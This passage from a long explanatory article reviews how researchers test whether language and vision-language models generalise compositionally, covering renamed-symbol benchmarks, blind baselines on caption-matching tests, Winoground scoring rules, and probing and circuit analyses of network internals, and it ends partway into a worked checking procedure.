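| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

The best conventional planning program in the comparison solved 234 tasks, and names don't affect its results. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within three tasks of that without meaningful names.

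New tasks with random names rule out memorised answers and familiar words, but not familiar structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight areas from their structure alone, including the puzzle game Sokoban. In Corrêa and colleagues' results, it solved seven fewer tasks with random names in both groups, going from 104 to 97 in the areas it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the areas it never did. If recognition were the reason for its success, it should have lost less in the areas it recognised.

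A more recent paper can give a more pessimistic impression because it uses an older model. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B on 40 block-stacking problems. The model solved 67.5% of them with the original names, 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40.0% with all of them replaced. With so few problems, the 95% confidence intervals for the first and last figures overlap slightly. The relative loss from replacing all the names, about 41%, is the same as DeepSeek-R1's.

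*INDUCTION* (2026) tests whether models can find logical formulas that describe a concept. When the names in 30 problems were changed, GPT-5.2's correct answers rose from 20 to 22, and Gemini 3's fell from 12 to 10. These differences are too small to tell us much, and the original names were already letters like P and Q, so changing them removed little meaning.

Language puzzles are a harder test because a model that already knows the language can solve them without the intended reasoning. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives some words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, and the solver must work out the rules. Khouja and colleagues respelled the foreign words by exchanging letters, taking care to preserve the patterns. For example, the Turkish ending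 that means "without" is -siz after e or i and -suz after o or u. A respelling that split up these pairs of vowels would hide the rule solvers need to find.

The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, but none scored above 48% on the respelled ones, where GPT-5 did best. Scores fell most for widely spoken languages, by 59 points on a Japanese problem and 57 on an Italian one. They fell by a similar amount on five problems that the Olympiad had not yet published, so memorised solutions can't explain the whole loss. Much of it must come from models no longer being able to use their knowledge of the languages.

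Some of the drop in scores also comes from the strange spelling. Khouja and colleagues gave six of the easier problems to 172 people, and those with the respelled versions scored 5.7 points lower. Models that reason at length before answering lost 5.8 points on the same six problems. This comparison is more informative than the direct test of tokenisation, which used one weak model, Aya-23-35B. Putting a dash between all the letters reduced its score from 8.7% to 5.1% on the original problems and from 5.0% to 4.5% on the respelled ones. Khouja and colleagues take this as evidence that tokenisation isn't the cause, but the scores are too close to zero to support much of a conclusion.

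Other tests change more than the names. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) rewords questions in logically equivalent but less direct ways. Models that reason at length, including GPT-5, did roughly 20–30% worse on the reworded questions, while people did almost perfectly on both versions. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) keeps the programming problems the same but changes the language. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript, but the scores were between 0% and 11% in five languages that hardly anyone uses. Public projects in these languages are 340 to 60,000 times rarer than in Python. But the languages' inventors also made them difficult on purpose, so without results from human programmers we can't tell how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity.

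Newer models have since replaced all the models in these tests, so the failures may not apply to current models. The planning results suggest that the loss from new names shrinks as models improve. New names reduced the number of tasks solved by 100% for GPT-4.1, about 25% for GPT-5 and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Pretraining as evidence about language

Pretraining can contaminate a test, but it is also how a model learns English. People learn their language from years of hearing and reading it, and we don't disqualify them from tests for that. The adults who learned Kim and Smolensky's artificial language already had a lifetime of experience with English. A model that has learned from web pages that subjects can contain phrases like "on the table", and then applies this in an unfamiliar notation, has generalised usefully.

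This reply works for general knowledge of English, but it doesn't justify testing a model on familiar words. Tests for people already make this distinction. In Jean Berko's "wug test" of 1958, children learned the name of one wug and then had to say what two of them were called. They could have any amount of experience with English, as long as they hadn't heard the test word before the test. Kim and colleagues imagine the same test with "slug". A child who answered "slugs" might have heard that word before, so the answer wouldn't be evidence that the child had learned a rule for plurals.

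By that standard, the version of COGS with nonsense strings is the closest equivalent for a pretrained model. T5 got 74–80% of the lexical cases right on that version, and it did no worse with words in new positions than in familiar ones. It had some trouble with the strings, but it could still use a word in a new position.

Someone who only wants to know whether a model will interpret new sentences correctly doesn't need to know where it learned to do so. The source does matter for the claim that the model learns as people do, because pretraining can use far more text than a person could ever read. T5 was pretrained on about a trillion tokens. A person who read 300 words a minute, 16 hours a day, for 80 years would read about 8.4 billion words, or about 1% of that.

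## Tests with pictures, and models that pass without looking

Replacing the words in a test removes help from earlier training, but it doesn't show whether a model needs the whole test item. Researchers can check this by withholding something the task is supposed to require, such as the picture in a question about a picture, and measuring how far the score falls. A model tested this way is called a blind baseline. If it scores well above chance, it can guess some of the answers from what remains. Cutting the link in SCAN decoders followed the same logic, but a blind baseline is simpler because it doesn't require altering the network.

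### Choosing a caption

In many tests of composition with pictures, a model has to choose which of several captions fits a photograph. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a benchmark with more than 50,000 such choices. One photograph shows a horse eating grass, and the captions are "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Both captions contain the same words, so recognising a horse and grass isn't enough to choose between them.

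ARO has 23,937 items of this kind about relations. In another 28,748 items, the attributes in the caption are swapped, so that a crouched cat and an open door become an open cat and a crouched door. Guessing would score 50% on average on both sets. Two other tasks put the real caption among four scrambled versions, so guessing would score 20%.

CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and measures how closely they match. CLIP chose the right attributes only 62% of the time. BLIP, another model, reached 88% on attributes but gave an 81% probability to a caption that had the grass eating the horse.

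Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the weakness to training, in which such models learn to match pictures with their captions. The wrong captions usually describe quite different scenes, so a model can pick the right one from its words without using their order. When the researchers shuffled the words of the captions in two standard matching tests, most models lost little accuracy. They then trained CLIP further with rearranged captions as wrong answers. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on relations, up from CLIP's 63%, and 86% and 91% on the two word-order tasks, up from 46% and 59%.

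### Hiding the picture

A model can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without a picture, so these gains may not show progress in composition. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two models that process only text. One, Vera, estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other judges grammar. Each picked the caption it scored higher. The table compares the better of the two with the best of 17 CLIP models on ARO and two similar benchmarks, CREPE and VL-CheckList.

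| Test | Better text-only model | Best CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 61.7% | 53.9% |
| ARO, attributes | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| ARO, word order (COCO captions) | 74.3% | 44.9% |
| ARO, word order (Flickr30k captions) | 76.3% | 52.5% |
| CREPE, swapped words | 70.8% | 32.7% |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 85.7% | 77.0% |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 82.5% | 87.9% |

A text-only model came first on nine of the ten tasks in the study because programs had generated the incorrect captions by swapping, replacing or shuffling words. This produced phrases like "Empty zebras" and "Olives and grape inside a plate", which are implausible or ungrammatical whatever the picture shows.

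CLIP's poor results on ARO still show a weakness, since it failed on items that a model could often get right without using the picture. But a high score like NegCLIP's could come either from understanding the picture or from detecting odd captions.

Hsieh and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to write fluent, sensible captions to replace the odd ones. For example, "A man is in a kitchen making pizzas" might become "A woman is in a kitchen making pizzas". People then discarded any new caption that was still true of its picture.

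Finally, the researchers removed items so that neither text-only model could do better than chance. For each item, they calculated how much higher each model scored the true caption than the false one, and grouped the items by these two gaps. Suppose 40 items had gaps of about +0.3 and +0.1, and 25 had gaps of about −0.3 and −0.1. They would keep 25 from each group. The resulting benchmark, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 items, and both models score between 49% and 50% on it. Those scores follow from how the items were selected, so they aren't evidence that other clues are absent.

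Models like NegCLIP gained far less on the new test. The next table compares CLIP after ordinary further training with CLIP after further training that included one kind of wrong caption. The old-style tests use that same kind of wrong caption.

| Wrong captions in training | Old-style test | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | 77.1% → 94.5% | 84.8% → 88.3% |
| Swapped words | 68.8% → 94.5% | 70.8% → 76.2% |
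| Added "no" or "not" | 61.2% → 99.5% | 85.6% → 85.8% |

None of SugarCrepe's captions contain "no" or "not", so the last row uses the nearest equivalent, captions that mention something extra. People scored at least 95% on every test in the table.

Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise artificial captions. Some of the difference might instead occur because ChatGPT's captions are unlike the training captions, but even then the models' new skill would be narrow. The gain of about five points on swapped words may be a real improvement.

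### What a blind baseline can show

Two years later, SugarCrepe turned out to have the same problem. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, trained a model to write captions and then gave it SugarCrepe's captions without the pictures. It scored 82.4%, while a standard CLIP model that had the pictures scored 72.9%. Averaging Hsieh and colleagues' results in the same way gives 81.9% for the best of their 17 CLIP models.

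One clue was length. A language model gives a caption the log-probability

log P(caption) = Σ log P(wordᵢ | earlier words).

Every term is zero or negative, so extra words tend to lower the total. Many of SugarCrepe's wrong captions add something to the true one, such as a squirrel to a caption about an elephant. The language model LLaMA2-13B got 92.0% of the items with an added object right when the caption with the higher total counted as its answer. When Udandarao and colleagues divided each total by the caption's length, accuracy fell to 16.3%.

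They also tested several text-only models on the whole benchmark. The grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues had used for balancing scored 52.7%. Two models from the same family scored 67.8% and 68.5%, and a different language model, Flan-T5-XL, scored 79.5%. A low text-only score therefore shows only that the models tested found no useful clue in the text. Even if no text-only model could succeed, the test might not require composition, because a model might pass by using the picture while ignoring how the words fit together.

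A high blind score discredits a test as evidence of composition, because a model can get the same score by a shortcut, but it doesn't show that a particular model took the shortcut. On SugarCrepe items with a replaced object, CLIP scored 90.9% and the blind captioning model 71.6%. On items with an added attribute, CLIP scored 68.2% and the blind model 99.3%. CLIP was evidently using the pictures, even though its average was lower than the blind model's. Reporting blind scores for each kind of item makes such differences visible.

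### Commands in a grid world

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) extends SCAN by making an agent walk to an object, which it can't do reliably without knowing where the object is. In this benchmark, gSCAN, each command comes with a six-by-six grid containing the agent and shapes of different colours and sizes. For "walk to the small red circle cautiously", a network must find the circle and write the actions that take the agent there and make it look both ways before each step.

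The table gives scores on the main splits for Ruis and colleagues' network and for a Transformer that Qiu, Hu and colleagues tested a year later in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (2021). Their Transformer passes information in both directions between the command and the grid.

| What training leaves out | Original network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 97.7% | 99.95% |
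| Descriptions of a target as a "yellow square" | 55.0% | 99.9% |
| Red squares as targets | 23.5% | 99.3% |
| Circles of size 2 described as "small" | 35.0% | 99.0% |
| Pushing squares of size 3, which need two pushes per cell | 92.5% | 99.98% |
| Targets to the south-west | 0% | 0% |
| "Cautiously", except in one example | 0% | 0% |
| "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 22.7% | 22.2% |

Qiu and colleagues said the benchmark was almost solved except for the last three splits. On the two splits with adverbs, the Transformer's agent still reached the right cell in 98% and 88% of cases. It could find the target, so most of the remaining difficulty was in combining actions, as in the original SCAN.

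Interpreting the original network's 35.0% on small circles requires knowing the chance level for each kind of item. When a command mentioned the circle's colour as well as its size, the grid always contained exactly two circles of that colour. A network that ignored "small" would therefore pick the right one half the time, and the original network scored 53% on these commands.

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *ReaSCAN*, found more words that a network could ignore. Finding a "yellow square" required both the colour and the shape in only 62.7% of the test items. In the rest, one of the two was enough. A network could also ignore word order, because gSCAN's grammar allows only one sensible arrangement of scrambled words such as "cautiously square the to red walk".

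The unnecessary words can inflate a middling score but can't explain the Transformer's 99.9%. Suppose a network used only the more helpful of "yellow" and "square", and guessed between two candidates whenever it needed both. It would score about

37.3% + 62.7%/2 ≈ 69%.

The Transformer must therefore have combined colour and shape. But it could have done so by treating the command as an unordered collection of words, without using its structure.

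In ReaSCAN, the new benchmark, the network needs the structure of the command to find the target reliably. A command might send the agent to the circle "that is in the same column as a blue cylinder and that is in the same row as a small red circle". The grid also contains shapes the network would pick if it ignored one of the clauses or attached "small red" to the cylinder. On commands with two such clauses, a network like the original gSCAN one averaged 52.8%. When Wu and colleagues trained and tested the network on grids filled with random shapes instead, it scored 89.8%. The commands were equally complex, so the difference came from how easily the network could find the target without using the whole description.

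A more specialised network, which represents the objects and their relations as a graph, scored 99.0% on ReaSCAN's ordinary test. On held-out combinations, its score dropped from 99.1% in gSCAN to 92.3% in ReaSCAN for "yellow square", and from 80.3% to 42.1% for red squares as targets. It scored 22.1% on commands with one clause nested inside another, which it had not seen in training. Complex commands alone can't explain these drops, because the ordinary test contains them too.

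### Scoring rules that hide ability

Tests with pictures can also make a model look worse than it is. The main example is *Winoground* (2022), a benchmark of 400 items, each with two pictures and two captions made of the same words. In one item, the captions differ only in who kisses whom. Write s₀₁ for the score a model gives to picture 0 with caption 1, and so on, where matching numbers belong together. An item passes

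- the text score if each picture gets its own caption: s₀₀ > s₀₁ and s₁₁ > s₁₀;
- the image score if each caption gets its own picture: s₀₀ > s₁₀ and s₁₁ > s₀₁;
- the group score if it passes both.

In this design, any model that doesn't see the pictures has to prefer the same caption both times, so its text score is exactly zero. Udandarao and colleagues recommend tests of this kind for that reason.

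The group score is strict, however. If scores were random, an item would pass only when the two correct pairings got the two highest of the four scores, a probability of 1/6, or 16.7%. CLIP scores 9.0%, well below chance. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports 13.3% for the much newer SigLIP 2-Giant, which is also below chance.

*Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) attributes much of this to some pictures scoring higher than others with both captions. Suppose picture 0 scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.28 with the other, while picture 1 scores 0.26 with its own and 0.25 with the other. The model picks the right caption for each picture, but it fails the item because it picks the wrong picture for caption 1, where 0.28 is higher than 0.26.

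Their correction removes from each picture's list of numbers whatever it shares with the average of the two captions. CLIP scales all captions to the same length, so

(C₀ + C₁) · (C₀ − C₁) = |C₀|² − |C₁|² = 0.

The average is therefore at right angles to the difference between the captions. Only that difference determines which caption scores higher for a picture, so the correction never changes which one does. Anudeep and Poddar prove that the group score after the correction equals the original text score. For CLIP, the correction raises the group score from 9.0% to 31.0%. The other 69% of items still fail because at least one picture gets the wrong caption.

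Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, propose a more generous rule. An item passes if the correct pairings have the higher total, s₀₀ + s₁₁ > s₀₁ + s₁₀. The table compares the three rules.

| Rule | Chance | CLIP | SigLIP-SO400M | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group score | 16.7% | 9.0% | 12.3% | 69.8% |
| Text score | 25% | 31.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
| Matching | 50% | 64.5% | 70.0% | 91.4% |

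Zhu and colleagues conclude that the group score systematically underestimates models, and that GPT-4.1 has exceeded the estimated human score of 85.5%. Training a model further on the pairing it chose can turn a pass under matching into a pass under the group score. But they acknowledge that this step would also raise a random guesser's group score from 16.7% to 50%.

The human figure comes from the group score without any such help, so the comparison favours GPT-4.1. One way to allow for chance is to calculate how far each score gets from chance towards 100%. GPT-4.1 covers 83% of that distance under matching, and people cover 83% under the group score. GPT-4.1's result is impressive, but it isn't a clear lead over people.

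Matching is also a weaker test of whether a model can pick the right caption for a single picture. Every item that passes the text score also passes matching, so CLIP gets the pairing right but gives at least one picture the wrong caption in 33.5% of the items (64.5 − 31.0). *MASS* (2025) prefers the group score because scoring an item's captions separately can overestimate a model.

Some of Winoground's difficulty has little to do with composition. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the items needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording. On a small group of items that depend on pragmatics (how people use language in context), people had a group score of only 41.2%.

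How much of the hidden ability is useful depends on the task. Matching helps with sorting two pictures under two known captions, but when there is one picture and two captions, neither matching nor the correction changes which caption the model scores higher. The correction also needs the actual pair of captions. When Anudeep and Poddar replaced the correction with adjustments that were the same for every item, the best one raised CLIP's group score by only 0.75 points.

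## Evidence from inside the model

A better scoring rule can change how many answers count as right, but it can't show how a model arrived at them. Checking the claim that the model represents the parts and combines them requires examining its activations, which are the numbers the network computes at each layer from input to output.

### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that tries to read some fact about the input from the activations. To probe a SCAN network for verbs, one would run it on many commands, record the list of numbers h that it computes for each, and fit a score for every verb:

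score(verb) = w(verb) · h + b(verb).

Fitting the probe changes only its weights, w and b, not the network. If the correct verb gets the highest score in commands not used for fitting, the activations distinguish "jump twice" from "walk twice".

That result is modest because the word "jump" is in the input, and a network could pass it along unchanged. A more demanding probe would look for something the network has to work out, such as which verb "twice" applies to in "walk and jump twice". Even then, the network might not use what the probe finds. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, point out that models sometimes fail even when their representations contain the information they need. Probing can therefore show that a model represents the parts, but not that it combines them, which the claim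 about procedure also requires.

### Causal intervention

An intervention changes something inside the network and checks whether the output changes as the rules predict. Soulos and colleagues did this with a recurrent network that scored 98.47% on SCAN's random split. The network compresses each command into a list of 100 numbers, its encoding, and then writes the actions from that list. They tested whether the encoding was close to a sum with one term for each word:

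e(command) ≈ W · Σ (word ⊗ role) + b.

Here "word" and "role" are lists of numbers, and the role roughly describes the word's place in the command. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, so a word contributes a different term in each role. W and b convert the sum to the right size.

A second network learned up to 50 roles. When the decoder received the sum in place of the real encoding, it wrote the right actions for 94.83% of the commands. The second network could blend several roles for one word, and the blend might have carried extra information, but the figure was still 92.44% with exactly one role per word. Six hand-designed schemes, such as numbering the words from left to right, reached at most 44%.

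The equation also tells us how to edit an encoding. To turn "jump twice" into "walk twice", one would add

W · ((walk − jump) ⊗ role)

and expect the decoder to write WALK WALK. Soulos and colleagues report that edits based on their equation changed the output in the predicted way. This is direct evidence for the claim about procedure, because the network must be using the terms that the edits changed.

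However, this evidence covers only familiar kinds of combination. The network was trained on the random split, and similar networks in Bastings and colleagues' work scored perfectly on that split but very badly on the jump split. An encoding can have a place for the verb even if a verb the network has seen only as the bare command "jump" does not fit into it.

An intervention also tests only the hypothesis behind it. Exchanging two verbs shows whether the model represents the verb as a separate, replaceable term. It doesn't show whether the decoder has one general rule for "twice" or several narrower ones, or whether a different mechanism handles unedited commands.

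### Circuit analysis

Circuit analysis tries to find which components of a network carry out a computation, and what each of them contributes. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, did this for a Transformer with two layers for reading and two for writing. Its task resembles the one Lake and Baroni used for meta-learning. Each prompt contains a question, the meanings of some symbols, and examples of how functions work:

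`B S A | A = red | B = blue | A S B = blue red`

The last part shows that S reverses the order of its two neighbours, so the answer to "B S A" is "red blue". The network scored 98% on 2,000 prompts whose sets of definitions had not appeared together in training.

Tang and colleagues traced the answer backwards through the attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. For the first word of the answer, the circuit works like this:

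1. Some heads mark each colour with the place of its symbol in the question. A comes third in "B S A", so "red" gets the mark "third", and "blue" gets "first".
2. In the example "A S B = blue red", other heads mark each colour with the place of its symbol to the left of the equals sign. "Blue" stands for B, which comes third.
3. The writing part of the network picks up the mark on the first colour of that example, "third".
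4. An output head finds the colour whose mark from the question matches, which is "red", and copies it into the answer.

For the second word, the network repeats the last two steps with the next colour in the example. None of the steps depends on which symbols or colours the prompt contains, as one would expect of a rule for S. The procedure is much like one of Bruns's hand-written RASP programs, except that the network learned it.

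To check the circuit, Tang and colleagues swapped the position information of A and B at the first step and changed nothing else. The output head then shifted its attention from "red" to "blue", as their account predicts. The written answers did not change completely, because several heads do similar jobs and an edit to one leaves the others working.

Of the three methods, this one provides the most evidence about procedure, since it covers both the parts and how the network combines them. It can also help test the claim about behaviour, because someone who knows the mechanism can work out which untested inputs might make it fail. But the work took a lot of manual effort on a tiny network, and each question applied only one function. Tang and colleagues leave open whether larger models contain similar circuits. Most of the evidence from circuits comes from small networks like this one, so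 it can't establish how a large language model gets its answers.

### Subnetworks for parts of a task

A less laborious approach is to test whether a network has separate mechanisms for separate parts of a task. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks to find the odd one out among four pictures. In three of the pictures, one shape is inside another and touches it, and the fourth breaks this rule. A network could check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or it could learn a single template for the whole arrangement.

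To tell these apart, they froze the trained network and searched for a mask that switches off some of its weights, leaving a subnetwork that can judge only "inside". Then they removed that subnetwork from the full network. A network with separate machinery should behave as follows.

| | Odd picture differs in "inside" | Odd picture differs in "touching" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the "inside" subnetwork | does well | does badly |
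| Everything except that subnetwork | does badly | does well |

A network with a single template should show no difference between the columns. Lepori and colleagues mostly found the pattern in the table, both in image networks and in a small language model that judged whether a verb agreed with its subject. The evidence was mixed in networks trained on number and touching, where "touching" had a compact subnetwork of its own but the computation of "number" seemed to be spread more widely.

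Choosing which of millions of weights to keep is itself a kind of learning, so the search might create a skill the network never had. Lepori and colleagues therefore ran the same search on untrained networks. Three of their results, including the one for "number", did not differ significantly from those from the untrained networks. The other results did, which makes them better evidence of something the networks had learned. Pretraining made the separation more consistent in the language model but not in the image networks.

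These experiments address the claim about procedure, and the comparison with untrained networks also bears a little on acquisition, because nobody built the separate machinery in. The experiments don't connect this machinery to success on new combinations, a question Lepori and colleagues leave for future work. They also describe a less encouraging earlier study by Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, in which subnetworks that handled one portion of SCAN often failed on others. This suggests that the networks did not reuse their parts, but the researchers did not search for a subnetwork for a single operation, such as the repetition that "twice" calls for.

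### Homomorphism error

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, apply Montague's equation to activations instead of meanings. Let Φ(x) be a network's activations for the expression x at some layer, and let ⋆ be an operation that a small extra model learns. The homomorphism error of the layer is

HE = average of d( Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂), Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂) ),

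where e₁ ∘ e₂ is the combined expression and d is a distance, in this case the mean squared difference. The error is zero if the activations for the whole always follow from those for the parts. An and Du measure it separately for modifiers ("jump twice") and for sequences ("look then walk").

In one study, researchers trained small Transformers from scratch on a simplified version of SCAN with verbs and the words "twice", "thrice" and "then". The training commands contained at most four verbs and the test commands between five and twelve, so the test mainly measured whether the models could handle longer commands. In some versions of the training data, they inserted meaningless words, as in "foo jump bar thrice then look baz", without changing the correct output.

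| Training data | Accuracy on longer commands | Modifier error |
|---|---|---|
| One verb per command | 35–47% | 0.015–0.018 |
| Up to two, three or four verbs | 40–60% | 0.005–0.007 |
| Up to two verbs, no meaningless words | about 47% | about 0.002 |
| Up to two verbs, 15 meaningless words | about 42% | about 0.012 |

Increasing the number of layers from one to ten made almost no difference to accuracy or error. As the number of meaningless words rose from 0 to 15, a fitted curve relating modifier error to average accuracy accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy, but accuracy varied by only about five points. The meaningless words also affected both quantities, so the two would move together even if neither affected the other.

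An and Du therefore trained a second set of networks with an extra penalty on the modifier error. The error fell clearly (p = 0.0001), and accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.023) over five seeds. This is better evidence than the correlation because the penalty was the only difference between the two sets.

It is less clear that the penalty has anything to do with composition. For "jump twice", An and Du do not measure the activations of the whole phrase independently. They define them as the average of the activations at its two words:

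Φ(jump twice) = ½ (h_jump + h_twice).

When they measure the error, ⋆ receives h_jump and has to predict this average. It already has the first half, so the lowest error it can reach is

¼ × (lowest error in predicting h_twice from h_jump).

A network whose activations at "twice" were identical in every command would get a perfect result, even though those activations would contain no information about the verb. During training with the penalty, ⋆ also receives h_twice and could bring the penalty to zero by averaging its two inputs. The gain in accuracy may be real, but showing where it comes from would require a control with a penalty unrelated to composition. The general formula is still a good way to state the claim about procedure, provided that one measures the whole separately from its parts. Since none of these networks scored above about 60%, the results are weak evidence about networks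 with near-perfect scores.

### Parts that a model represents but can't combine

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* sums up earlier work by calling compositional representations necessary but not sufficient for compositional behaviour. There is good evidence that they aren't sufficient.

*When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?* (Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues, 2024) uses numerical tasks built from six modules. Each task mixes some of the modules into a formula that turns an input into an output. A Transformer receives several example inputs and outputs, has to work out which mixture produced them, and predicts the output for a new input. Training excluded certain combinations of modules.

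The Transformer did fairly well on familiar combinations and failed on new ones. Yet a linear probe fitted only on familiar combinations could recover the correct mixture from the Transformer's activations on new ones. The network had identified the parts but couldn't use them to compute the answer. When Kobayashi and colleagues made the Transformer's output pass through a separate component that builds the formula from a description of the mixture, the modified network generalised to new combinations.

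Something similar may happen on COGS. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025) cites a study by Yao and Koller, which concluded that the part of a network that processes the sentence encodes the information needed for the hard cases, but the part that generates the formula doesn't use it. In work on images, *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) similarly reports that even completely separate representations of each factor are often not enough for a model to handle new combinations.

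In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found a closer link between representation and behaviour. They used a related family of tasks, but gave the network a description specifying which modules each task combined. They tried six kinds of description, including plain language and sets of examples, and trained networks of different sizes with each. Differences in how well a linear probe could recover the modules from the hidden layers accounted for 84–93% of the variation in the networks' success on new combinations.

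In one version, the input listed the modules explicitly, so every network started with them perfectly separated. The networks that failed on new combinations lost this information in their deeper layers, whereas in the failure Kobayashi and colleagues found, the network kept the information but didn't use it. Probing only the early layers would have missed the difference between the networks that succeeded and those that failed, so a probing result means little if the reader doesn't know which layer it came from.

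### High scores without compositional representations

The other half of the summary, that compositional representations are necessary, is harder to establish, although Redhardt and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to settle it. They show that if a model gets nearly all the tasks in a family right, and no two tasks give the same outputs too often, then some decoder can recover the parts of a task from the description the model receives. For example, if the model is right 99% of the time and any two tasks differ on more than 20% of inputs, the decoder can be right at least 90% of the time.

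However, such a decoder can work from the model's behaviour alone. It can collect the model's answers to many inputs under a given task description, then pick the task whose correct answers match them best. A lookup table with the right answer for every combination would pass this test as easily as a model that composes. The theorem therefore implies nothing about the form of a model's internal representations. The linear probes give evidence about that, but only for the networks that Redhardt and colleagues examined.

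A clear counterexample would be a trained network that scores close to 100% on combinations absent from its training data but demonstrably doesn't represent their parts. The literature seems to contain no such case so far, but two studies come close.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave pretrained language models two-step questions. In one task, the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". In another, it had to give the birth year of a film's director, so *Cape Fear* leads to Martin Scorsese and then to 1942. They tracked the intermediate answer by converting the activations at each layer into a ranking of possible next words, as if the model had to answer at that point.

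In Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, the English opposite appeared clearly before the Spanish word. For films, the director didn't appear at any layer, even when the model gave the right year. Across tasks, the strength of the intermediate answer accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy. The direct route was more common in tasks where adding one fixed list of numbers to the representation of the question brought it close to that of the answer.

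The ranking method can detect only what the activations hold in a form close to output words, although Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second decoding method and with interventions. The larger problem is that the combinations weren't held out, so Llama may have learned a link between a film and a year directly from its pretraining text. It also failed on 20–100% of the questions for which it could do both steps separately, depending on the task. The study shows that individual correct answers can come without a detectable intermediate step, so a correct answer isn't enough to infer the procedure.

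Kumon and Yanaka tested combinations that were definitely new. They trained Transformers from scratch to translate English into Japanese or into logical forms, using sentences in which phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects. In the test sentences, such phrases modified indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". The whole network scored 47.0% on translation and 55.3% on logical forms. Using a mask like the one in *Break It Down*, they found subnetworks that scored 91.4% and 91.2%, respectively.

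Kumon and Yanaka then erased information about grammar from the activations, layer by layer, so that no linear classifier could recover it. Erasing all information about phrase boundaries reduced the subnetworks' accuracy to almost zero. Erasing only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects, which the test sentences require, reduced accuracy much less. They conclude that the subnetworks rely partly on a solution that isn't compositional.

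This is the nearest thing to a high score without compositional representations, but the subnetworks did use grammar to a large extent. "Not compositional" here means only that some answers stayed correct without one kind of grammatical information. Kumon and Yanaka also used examples of the new structure to choose which weights to keep, so 91% is not a score on a truly unfamiliar structure. The network given no such examples got about half the sentences right.

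Kumon and Yanaka also repeated the analysis at different stages of training, which gave some evidence about how the network learned. In the translation task, the subnetwork's accuracy after the erasure hardly changed from epoch 200 of 500 onwards, while its accuracy without the erasure kept rising. The network had apparently learned the shortcut early and learned to use grammar more slowly. More varied training data helped too. When Kumon and Yanaka added sentences with relative clauses attached to both direct and indirect objects, the whole network did much better on the test, and almost all of the improvement disappeared when they erased the information about phrases attached to indirect objects.

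## A procedure for checking a near-perfect score

Tracing a circuit inside a network takes far more work than rescoring its answers, so it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work. The following example and all its scores are invented. A team fine-tunes a pretrained language model on the training set of SCAN's jump split. The model answers 99.5% of the 7,706 test commands correctly, which leaves 39 errors.

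### Before the first check

No single result could disprove the claim the team would like to make, that its model "understands composition". Reynolds recommends writing down a claim that observations can contradict, so the team writes that, after fine-tuning, the model correctly applies SCAN's rules to a verb that appeared only by itself in training, regardless of the verb's name, the notation of the answers or the number of linked commands. The claim can fail on any one of these three points alone.

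Next, the team lists the shortcuts that could have earned the same 99.5%. Two are easy to overlook. First, some methods enlarge the training set automatically, and *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* points out that several of these recreate test items and add them to the training data, so the model doesn't need to generalise. Second, a combination can be new in wording but not in effect. For example, reversing a list and then sorting it gives the same result as just sorting it. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) therefore argues that a test combination is truly new only if it maps inputs to outputs in a way that no training combination does. SCAN's jump split meets this criterion, because "jump" by itself is the only training command with JUMP in its answer.

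For each shortcut, the team picks the test that takes the least work and that a model relying on the shortcut would probably fail. It also writes down beforehand what result would count against the claim, because otherwise it could decide afterwards whether 94% was a success. A changed version of the test supports the claim if the whole 95% confidence interval for the score lies above 90%, and counts against it if the whole interval lies below 90%. If the interval includes 90%, the result is inconclusive. The 90% threshold is a judgement that allows a model that uses the rules to lose a few points to odd spelling.

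### Nine checks in order

| Check | Explanation it removes if the model passes |
|---|---|
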